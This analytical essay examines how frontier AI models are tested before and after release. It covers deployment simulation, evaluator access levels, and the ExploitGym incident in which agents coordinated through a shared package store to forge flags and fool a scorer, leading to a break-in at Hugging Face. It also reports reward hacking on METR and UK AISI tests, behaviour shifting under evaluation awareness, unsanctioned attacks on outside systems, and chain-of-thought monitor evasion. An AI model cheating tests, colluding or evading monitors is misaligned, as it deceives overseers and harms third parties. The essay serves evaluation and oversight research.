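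The criticism applies to some parts of a system card more than others. OpenAI's jailbreak test for GPT-5.6 uses attackers that adapt and escalate over a conversation, and Anthropic's system card lists a section on multi-turn testing in its contents. But multi-turn jailbreak tests still involve an attacker, and most customers aren't trying to attack the model.

### Forecasting behaviour from real conversations

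To test ordinary use, OpenAI uses deployment simulation, the method behind its forecast for Sol. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It applies the replay method from the employees' coding sessions to customers' chats. After removing information that could identify users, staff take a random sample of recent conversations and have the new model write one reply in each. An automated grader counts how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour. If the company releases the model, staff run the same grader on its real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

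The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models from August 2025 to March 2026. In the main test, the researchers committed to forecasts for GPT-5.4 in 20 categories before looking at the real rates. They had updated the method after GPT-5.4's release, so the forecasts were blind to the outcome but not strictly made before launch. They also made retrospective forecasts for earlier models.

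When a category's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older test, which uses difficult prompts, did so in 7 of 13. But a developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

A forecast of no change is a tougher comparison. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories and was no better on average. The researchers point out that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories, which makes "no change" hard to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate of misbehavior changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation beat the no-change forecast in 8. It seems useful for warning of large changes but mediocre at predicting small ones.

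Williams and colleagues underestimated the rate of "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 continue its own past conversations and compared the results with its real behaviour. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They estimate that with a perfect simulated environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

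OpenAI has since improved the method. For the GPT-5.6 card, it had GPT-5.5 continue its own past conversations and found a median error of 1.2-fold. But it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method too much since making them. The card therefore lacks a comparison of forecasts with outcomes, which is the most valuable part of the method for outsiders.

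The grader is another weak point because it is also an OpenAI model. Anthropic warns that automated judges can miss harmful information and may favour models from their own developer. Checking the forecast afterwards doesn't solve this, because a grader that can't detect some kind of misbehaviour will miss it both in the simulation and in real use, and the forecast will look accurate.

Tools are harder to simulate than chat. A coding agent may run commands that change files or contact other computers, and letting an untested model do that on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI's researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses using the original session, a copy of the code and a database of past responses. They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, then ran the same check that OpenAI used on Sol's replays, in which a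 model tries to pick the real session. The checking model picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time without the extra material, and 49.5% of the time with all of it.

Sol took level 3 actions, the kind a reasonable user would strongly object to, in about 1 in 400 of the replayed coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Readers can use this rate to estimate how often they would run into such actions. A programmer who gives the model 20 tasks a day would see one about once a month.

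Evaluators without access to a company's data can use a weaker version of the method. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from 1.75-fold to 2.44-fold, and the simulation correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. An evaluator could learn something from this, but not enough to decide a close case.

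The method is unlikely to detect very rare disasters. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't show what a model will do with a tool that didn't exist at the time. The main study left out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, and each simulation covers only one reply. The researchers say that simulating more turns didn't meaningfully improve their estimates in early experiments, which is reassuring for chat but is little evidence of how an agent will behave when it works for days.

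### The Hugging Face incident

All of these methods concern what a model will do once customers have it, but the most serious known failure of 2026 happened during a test inside OpenAI.

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. It launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including Sol and a more persistent internal research model. The agents were supposed to work separately. Some were accidentally given impossible tasks and started looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count about 1,200 agents that used this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

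Within hours, the agents had worked out how to forge the "flag", the piece of data that proves a successful break-in. But their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject a forged flag, so they organised large projects to fool it. One of these projects grew into a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began on July 11 and involved about 700 agents, whose main aim seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the transcript check that the agents were trying to get around.

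OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 system card on July 9, the day after the message board appeared and two days before the attack. No test of a single agent would have predicted what happened, because the agents did things together that they could not have done alone. This was possible partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would get information for the others.

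OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to the internal model, a research prototype that the company never intended to release, and states that the agents ran without the safeguards that surround its products. The incident therefore doesn't show that the GPT-5.6 product was unsafe. But those safeguards are meant to protect the public from customers' use of the model, and Hugging Face needed protection from OpenAI's own test. Agents in OpenAI's tests also gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud systems, and OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

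Other tests have reached real systems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs and found three such cases, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. Two of the organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything. The test environments in these cases had been set up wrongly, whereas OpenAI's agents broke out through an unknown software flaw. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

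### Harm before release

METR had warned about this 18 months earlier. Its *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing before release suits products such as cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, but an AI model still inside the company can harm people who never use it. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the risk to a new plane crashing into people on the ground during a test flight.

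A break-in is the most visible kind of internal harm. Staff also work with versions that have no guardrails, which an employee or a thief could misuse. Models now write much of the code used to build the next model, so a badly behaved one could quietly sabotage experiments or hide inconvenient results. UK AISI describes simulations it has built of this last situation in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. They are a good example of a test designed around internal use, but if UK AISI runs them shortly before launch, the company's researchers may already have been using the model for months.

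Apollo Research goes further, arguing that testing the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident because it arose much earlier in development. It concludes that meaningful external testing requires evaluators inside the company, with the same access as employees. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it is one of four organisations that signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 to do such work.

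Apollo is right about the timing. The main model had no release date, so nobody would have sent it to outside testers for a pre-release evaluation. Even if someone had, the evaluation would probably have come after the breach. Testers could still have learned something useful. When METR tested Sol in June, it found more cheating than in any public model it had tested before. Sol took part in the incident, which began as an attempt to cheat on a test. METR's finding didn't predict a coordinated attack, but it was a good reason to watch large groups of agents closely, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the models behind them.

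The strongest objection to shifting attention away from release is that release multiplies the number of users. A company can monitor and discipline its own small staff, but after launch the model is available to millions of people, including criminals. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon is far more likely to be a customer than an employee, so testing capabilities and safeguards before launch is soon enough for this kind of danger. It is too late for sabotage, escape and other dangers that start with the model itself, because those begin as soon as the company gives the model tools.

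The objection is even stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. OpenAI can fix a jailbreak in Sol or withdraw the model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies, and anyone with some technical skill can train the refusals out of them. The test before release is the developer's last chance to decide against releasing the model, and it should measure what the model can do without safeguards. The arguments for earlier testing therefore support adding it to the final round, not replacing that round.

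### Which claims a pre-release test can support

Test results showing that a model can do something are the most likely to hold for the released version. UK AISI saw Sol complete a 32-step attack on a simulated network, so the tested version can do this with the tools used in the test, and a later version probably can too unless OpenAI has deliberately weakened it.

Claims about ordinary behaviour can also be fairly reliable when the behaviour is common and the new product resembles the old one. For example, OpenAI can test before launch, and check afterwards, whether Sol breaks the harassment policy about as often as GPT-5.5 in text chats. It can't do the same for a claim that Sol will not delete the wrong files, and it doesn't make that claim.

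A safeguard test is evidence of how the filters, as configured during the test, handle the attacks that testers tried. If the developer adds a tool or weakens a filter, it should run a new test and say when it has done so.

Testing a single agent on the final checkpoint cannot support the claim that a model is safe in large groups of agents, or that the company used it safely during development. Evidence for those claims has to come from monitoring and incident records, which the company holds.

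## Why are reasoning models hard to test?

Even if testers get the right version of a model and ask the right question, the model's behaviour can make the result misleading. It may cheat on the test and so look more capable than it is. It may also recognise that it is being tested, which evaluators call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. More time helps testers find cheating and do more runs, but it doesn't show what the model would have done if it had kept to the rules or believed the situation was real.

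### How training encourages cheating

If a grader has a flaw, reinforcement learning gives a model that exploits the flaw the same reward as one that solves the problem, and training strengthens both behaviors. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested whether exploiting such flaws carries over to new tasks. They compared four pairs of open-weight models. In each pair, the developer had trained the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model cheated more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. A 170% increase would raise a cheating rate of 10% to 27%.

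In one of their eight settings, the model has to read a set of task files and save an answer to each, but one file is empty. According to the prompt, the grader will check only that every task has an answer in roughly the right format. The model cheats if it invents an answer instead of reporting the empty file.

Some of the increase in cheating probably reflects skill rather than inclination, because models without the extra training sometimes couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. Raising a trained model's reasoning effort had a weaker effect than the extra training. Every model cheated more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped in three of six cases. Telling a model not to exploit the flaw, or giving it a way to abandon the task, reduced cheating substantially but didn't eliminate it.

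Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. In 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on a suite of general software tasks and in 30.4% on RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks. An evaluator who used only the first suite would have concluded that o3 rarely cheated.

Newer models still try to cheat on tests. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described attempts by every model in its analysis of cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the analysis covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs. The institute treats its rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may have missed cases.

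In one test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. More capable models did not consistently cheat more. AISI takes this as a sign that training details matter as well as capability. If so, developers can probably reduce cheating without making their models less capable.

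### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating did the most damage to METR's measurement of Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon in human working time, so a horizon of 11 hours doesn't mean that the model can run for 11 hours (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). To calculate the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's results that shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer, then finds the task length at which that chance is 50%.

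In one task, METR reports, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR had to decide how to score such runs, and the choice changed the result enormously:

| How METR scores a run with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As a failure (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
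| Not at all (METR drops the run) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Suppose, for example, that a suite has ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. A model solves four honestly, fails two without cheating, and cheats on the other four. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 40%, so the time horizon is below 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is well above 16 hours. If the evaluator drops the four runs, the rate is 67% but rests on only six tasks. METR's suite has few long tasks, so scoring a few of them differently can change the estimate a lot.

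None of the three methods for scoring runs with cheating is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure assumes the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may just have found a quicker way. Counting it as success credits the model with an ability the task wasn't designed to measure. It also puts the estimate far outside the suite's reliable range, because the tasks take people at most about a day, according to Transformer. Dropping the runs left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

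METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Even 11.3 hours is not a safe minimum, because any cheating that METR missed counts as honest success and raises the estimate. METR also believes that the prompts in its agent software and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

The problem has grown quickly. Counting the cheating as success would have raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by about 40%, but it raised the estimate for Sol, seven months later, more than twentyfold.

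With more time, METR could have closed the loopholes and rerun the tasks. This would have been worthwhile, although a persistent model may find new loopholes, which someone would also have to look for. UK AISI manually reviews transcripts for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and warns that this delays reliable results. It worries that faster release cycles will leave outside evaluators too little time for such reviews.

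### Measuring evaluation awareness

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often a model mentions in its chain of thought that it may be in a test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo Research found such remarks in 41.1% of Astra's runs at the second-highest reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's figure was 50.6%.

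This made Apollo's other results hard to interpret. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100, about 200 times as often. Apollo had only three days for its tests, with access to the chain of thought on two of them. Given the short window and Astra's high awareness of being tested, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. Apollo had been similarly cautious about Opus 4.6, for which it gave no formal assessment.

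A model that mentions being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Transformer reported that, in Apollo's work, Sol far less often mentioned being tested than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI warned that Sol could have noticed tests less often or noticed them without saying so.

To find out whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, researchers can edit its chain of thought and let it continue from there. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind that Apollo and OpenAI ran on o3. When the researchers removed the reasoning about being tested, o3's rate of covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because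 the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour. The effect was partial, since o3 still misbehaved fairly often when its reasoning mentioned a test.

Researchers can also look inside the model. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model put it into words. When Anthropic suppressed the related internal signals in Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Researchers have to infer what a pattern of activity means and can be wrong, but the suppression experiments suggest that the signals are related to behaviour.

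Apollo Research argues that evaluators should now assume that models are always aware of being tested, and that this awareness always materially affects the results of tests that only query the model. Assuming awareness is prudent, but assuming that it always has a material effect goes beyond the evidence, which comes from a few models and shows effects of quite different sizes.

OpenAI's simulation of its employees' coding sessions is one case where test awareness doesn't seem to explain the result. Astra showed signs of awareness in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and took about 53% fewer serious (level 3) actions than Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the reduction was still about 57%. This check can't rule out that the models recognized a test without saying so.

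### What testers see if a model recognises most tests

Suppose that a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary runs. It recognises 80% of tests, and it behaves well whenever it does. Testers then see misbehaviour only in the 20% of tests that the model takes for ordinary work:

0.20 × 2% = 0.4%

In 1,000 tests, the testers would find about 4 incidents instead of 20. Running more tests wouldn't correct this. After 100,000 runs, they would estimate a rate of 0.4%, with a margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points, when the true rate is 2%.

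The calculation depends on four assumptions: the model never misbehaves when it recognises a test; it is no better at recognising the tests in which it would misbehave than any others; the tests it doesn't recognise provoke misbehaviour as often as ordinary work does; and testers notice every incident.

The experiment on o3 suggests that the assumption about perfect behaviour is too pessimistic, at least for that model. Its rate of covert actions was about 45% lower with the test-aware reasoning than without it. If awareness reduces misbehaviour by 45% in the example, testers see:

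0.20 × 2% + 0.80 × 1.1% ≈ 1.3%

That is still too low, but much closer to the truth.

The assumption about which tests the model recognises may be too optimistic. A test that offers a model an easy chance to do something terrible may look more artificial than one that asks it to fix a bug. If the model would misbehave 2% of the time but recognises 98% of the tests that would tempt it, testers see a rate of only 0.04%. Deliberate provocation raises the measured rate. If the model recognises 80% of the tests, and the rest provoke misbehaviour five times as often as ordinary work does, testers see 2%, which matches the true rate only by coincidence.

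Testers can try to correct for awareness by discarding the runs in which the model mentions a test, as OpenAI did with its simulation. Suppose that the model in the example mentions a test in 500 of 1,000 runs and recognises one in another 300 without saying so. Discarding the 500 leaves 4 incidents in 500 runs, or 0.8%, which is double the original estimate but still well below 2%. To correct it fully, testers would need to know how often the model recognises a test without saying so, which they can't learn from its written reasoning.

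A model can also behave *worse* in a test if it believes that nothing around it is real. UK AISI gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by mistake. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of the challenge. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked such projects in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI reports that Astra often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, and that the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that the targets are fake, the test overstates the danger.

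Relying on that would be risky because models can be wrong about what is real. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before doing things they weren't allowed to do. Something similar may have happened at the institute. Between July 25 and 28, 2026, agents in one of its cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts. Some of these actions were aimed at real people and organisations. They failed, and the institute knows of no harm. The institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real, in a passage of its report quoted by Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI.

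### What the chain of thought adds

A model's actions can look the same whether it failed at a task or chose not to succeed, and its chain of thought sometimes shows which happened. Investigators of the Hugging Face incident also learned from the agents' chain of thought why they were trying so hard to fool a scorer.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, concluded that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. METR based this partly on how the models are built, which kept them from carrying out long chains of dependent steps without writing them down.

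But UK AISI found that models often cheated without reasoning about it at all. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much to write before each action, rarely wrote anything before breaking the rules. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model didn't cheat just because its chain of thought doesn't mention cheating.

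Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards isn't reliable either. When the institute questioned models about their attempts to cheat, the models described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time. They often said it was allowed, possibly because they had misunderstood the rules.

Developers can also make the chain of thought less informative by accident. If training penalises suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to leave out that reasoning without changing its behaviour. METR counts OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought as a good safety practice.

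Even so, OpenAI found that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI had another model, the monitor, read the chains of thought from Astra and Sol and answer questions about what each had done, then compared the answers with the facts. The monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning. Much of the difference arose because Astra writes less and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Astra also has more control over what it writes, and when researchers instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

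OpenAI stresses that the most worrying findings come from tests that told Astra to hide, so they show ability rather than inclination. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better in OpenAI's sabotage tests, and the most sensitive one missed almost nothing. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can conceal the long reasoning that a hard task requires. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical review, argues that the evidence doesn't justify this last claim. The objection has some force, since failing to find hidden reasoning doesn't prove there is none. Still, OpenAI published a result that makes its own product look worse, and its *Safety overview* (2026) accepts that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

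A monitor can also learn less when a model can do more work without writing anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate is rough because the test suite is nearly too easy for Astra. The same group's earlier median prediction was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028. METR's favourable conclusion about monitoring applied to models from early 2026 and may already be out of date for tasks of up to half an hour.

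### Is visible misbehaviour reassuring?

In its post on Sol, which OpenAI had the right to review, METR reasons that a company that caught Sol's open misbehaviour would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power or pretending to have good values. METR could be more worried about a future model with a much cleaner record.

Bad behaviour can be reassuring, and good behaviour suspicious, because METR is asking about the company's ability to detect problems as well as about the model's character. Sol's cheating still counts against the model, but it is also decent evidence that Sol wasn't good at hiding, because a model with a serious secret plan would have had good reason not to draw attention to itself by cheating so clumsily.

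The inference from catching small misbehaviour to catching large misbehaviour is weaker. Cheating on a coding task leaves traces in the code, and a model may not try to hide it, so catching many cases doesn't show that a lab would catch serious misbehaviour that a model did try to hide. METR itself noted that the incidents included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence, and those are only the attempts that OpenAI found.

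The argument also depends on someone monitoring the model's reasoning, and readable reasoning is of little use in a test that the monitoring doesn't cover. Two weeks after METR published the argument, OpenAI's agents began organising the projects that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Their reasoning was readable and, in hindsight, alarming, but nobody stopped them in time. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, including evaluations and training runs.

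Astra comes close to the case that METR said would worry it, because its visible misbehaviour fell sharply while its reasoning became harder to monitor. OpenAI built a test from the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the Hugging Face incident, and added a tempting but off-limits target. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on that target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives 48% for Sol and also 0% for Astra.

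An attack on a forbidden server shows up in the commands a model runs, whatever it writes in its chain of thought, so better hiding is not a good explanation for Astra's zero result. A more plausible worry is that Astra recognised it was being tested, because it often reasoned about whether the task was impossible on purpose. OpenAI didn't train Astra on this particular trap, but its training did penalise cheating elsewhere. OpenAI warns that the result is limited evidence about other situations.

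Astra also still misbehaves where testers can see it. In another of OpenAI's tests, it tried to get around a warning or a blocked action in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol, and UK AISI saw it attack simulated outsiders. On balance, it seems more likely that training has partly improved Astra than that Astra has learned to behave perfectly when tested. The case for a real improvement would be stronger if OpenAI's monitors caught deliberately planted misbehaviour by Astra at least as often as they did with Sol, but OpenAI found that monitors that read only the chain of thought caught it less often with Astra.

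## What may external evaluators see and publish?

In OpenAI's own tests, monitors did worse with Astra's reasoning than with Sol's. An outside evaluator could check this only with access to the raw chain of thought, and could report the result only if its agreement with OpenAI allowed that. The terms vary by company and evaluator, and even differed between two reports that METR published about five weeks apart.

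### Access, information and time

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three things a company can give an evaluator: access to the model, information about it, and time. Model access can be black-box, grey-box or white-box. With black-box access, the evaluator can only query the model and read what it writes. Grey-box access adds a view of some internal values and the ability to train the model further on the evaluator's own data. White-box access opens up all the internals. Charnock and colleagues combine these with information and time into three access levels:

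| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Queries, raw chain of thought, training checkpoints, a helpful-only version, filters on or off | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about internal test results, a description of the safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | As AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, the probability of each word the model writes, and the safety filters' responses | As AL1, plus the methods behind the internal tests and the model's settings | At least 20 business days |
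| AL3 | As AL2, plus all internal activity, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines, and the filters themselves | As AL2, plus a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as release decisions that depend on the evaluation's result. They also match the levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own reading of the Code, which they admit is open to interpretation.

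One kind of access can't fully replace another. For example, a hidden backdoor is very hard to find by querying a model, even for someone who has seen all the training data, and extra documents help little if an evaluator has no time to read them.

AL1's most demanding requirement is at least 20 business days of testing. Few if any disclosed testing windows for major models clearly meet it, so most of those evaluations fall short of the level Charnock and colleagues consider suitable for a minor update, however good the model access was.

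### Is the model hiding what it knows?

If a new model answers 20% of a set of virology questions correctly and its predecessor answered 50%, the new model may be worse at virology or may be underperforming on purpose.

At AL1, the evaluator can first give the questions to the helpful-only version. If that version scores 50%, the safety training was probably lowering the original's score. The evaluator can also test earlier checkpoints to see when the score fell, and read the chain of thought for any plan to fail on purpose. These checks would catch a model that hides its knowledge carelessly. But if every version scores 20% and the reasoning looks honest, the evaluator can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is hiding it skilfully.

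At AL2, the evaluator can fine-tune the model on a few hundred solved questions from other areas of biology. This training would teach the model hardly any virology but would reward it for trying. If its virology score then rose from 20% to 50%, it almost certainly already had the knowledge. If the score stayed at 20%, that would be evidence that the model wasn't hiding knowledge, though the training might have failed to draw out knowledge it had.

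AL2 also lets the evaluator see how likely the model was to give an answer that it didn't actually give. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If a correct answer is ten tokens long and the model gives each one a probability of 0.4, the probability of the answer is:

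0.4^10 ≈ 0.0001, or about 1 in 10,000

An evaluator who could only sample answers would need nearly 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this answer at least once. With the token probabilities, the evaluator could work out how likely the answer is in one calculation. If the model gives the correct answer a much higher probability than equally plausible wrong ones, yet never writes it, the model may well be more capable than its written answers show.

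This method works less well for reasoning models. The probability of the final answer depends on the chain of thought before it, which varies between attempts, so the evaluator has to average over many chains. The method also gives the probability of only one wording of the answer.

At AL3, the evaluator can look for deliberate failure that leaves no trace in what the model writes. One method is a probe, a small program that learns to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity. The evaluator could train it on runs in which the model was told to fail and runs in which it tried honestly, then apply it to the virology test. If the probe detects the pattern of failure there, that is evidence that the model failed deliberately, but not proof, because failing on instruction may look different inside the model from failing on its own initiative.

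A model would have to hide its knowledge in several different ways to pass at AL3, though passing would still not prove that it is hiding nothing. How well this works on the most capable models is uncertain. Charnock and colleagues found that white-box methods had been shown to work mainly on open models, and that no external evaluator had yet tried them on a closed one. They relied on public information, so there may have been private trials. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for the leading companies.

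### What companies grant in practice

The most detailed comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, much of it from the companies' own documents and survey answers. The figures describe the most generous access that any evaluator received.

| Company and model | Evaluators named | Longest window | Deepest model access reported |
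| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Not stated | Pre-release checkpoints, with full chain of thought for the misalignment tests |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI, UK AISI | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Helpful-only or base model without filters; chain of thought for those who need it |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo, Dreadnode, Vaultis | Over 2 weeks, at most 3 | Model with safety filters off |
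| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight, including Apollo, Irregular and SecureBio | Not stated | Helpful-only or base model without filters |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | Not stated | Not stated |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None; the company commissioned no testing | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max, Mistral Large 3 | None | Not stated | Not stated |

Google switched off the filters, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. A model without filters may still refuse a request, and evaluators can mistake the refusal for a lack of ability. OpenAI and Meta also provided versions without the training that makes a model refuse.

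None of the nine companies reports giving external evaluators grey-box or white-box access to the model itself. But OpenAI shared more about its safeguards with UK AISI, including the design of its monitoring system and the monitor models' chains of thought. The deepest access therefore seems to go to a government body and to cover the safeguards more than the model.

Three weeks is 15 business days, so even the longest windows that OpenAI and Google report are too short for AL1. Other evaluators, such as SecureBio, got less time.

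Changes in access have been mixed. In an earlier edition of the index, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, so Meta has improved a great deal. Google's longest window was over three weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro, more than for Gemini 3.1 Pro, though it didn't name the evaluators then. The window for 3.1 Pro may be shorter partly because the update was smaller, since Google doesn't count it as a new flagship under its safety framework. xAI reported a window of more than five weeks for Grok 4, the longest in either edition, but it didn't name the evaluators, and nobody outside the company can check the figure. xAI also didn't answer the 2026 survey.

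In the survey, OpenAI also acknowledged that external testers finished after it had given many of its own teams access to the model, while Meta said its testers finished before that point. Google acknowledged that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and had left them out of the model card.

Outsiders can also review the company's own tests instead of running new ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such a review for gpt-oss, an open-weight model. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it, which takes more computing power and expertise than most evaluators have. It showed outside reviewers its methods and results over several weeks, changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others. This seems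 a good use of outside expertise when repeating the work would be impractical. However, the Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent review of internal safety tests for any of the nine companies' current models.

### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets out "minimum operating conditions" for independent evaluations. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires that evaluators have enough technical access to assess whatever they are testing. It also recommends sharing system prompts, information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities where they matter to the evaluation.

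SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published how it meets the conditions:

- It asks for a version close to the product and for one without safety filters or safety training. It discloses which versions it got, and states publicly if the access was insufficient.
- It discloses any funding and other conflicts of interest, and never accepts payment that depends on the result.
- It chooses the methods and controls the analysis and the text of its own reports.
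- It reports which tests it ran, with which tools and settings, and how long it had access.
- Developers see the report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they can't redact results because they are unfavourable. SecureBio states whether any redactions materially affect its conclusions.

SecureBio also keeps some test questions entirely private and compares a model's scores on those with its scores on the rest. If the model does much better on the questions that others have seen, it may have learned them in training.

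The standard can't make a company give evaluators access to its model. An evaluator with too little access can decline the work or publish a warning, as SecureBio did when it disclosed that it had four days with Astra. A warning stops readers from mistaking a quick check for a full one, but it doesn't replace the missing tests.

### Who approves publication?

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 give the company much more control than SecureBio's terms suggest. Evaluators may use their work for research and academic publication, but they must first get OpenAI's written approval. OpenAI says it reviews the work to protect confidential information and check facts, but the clause doesn't limit refusals to those grounds.

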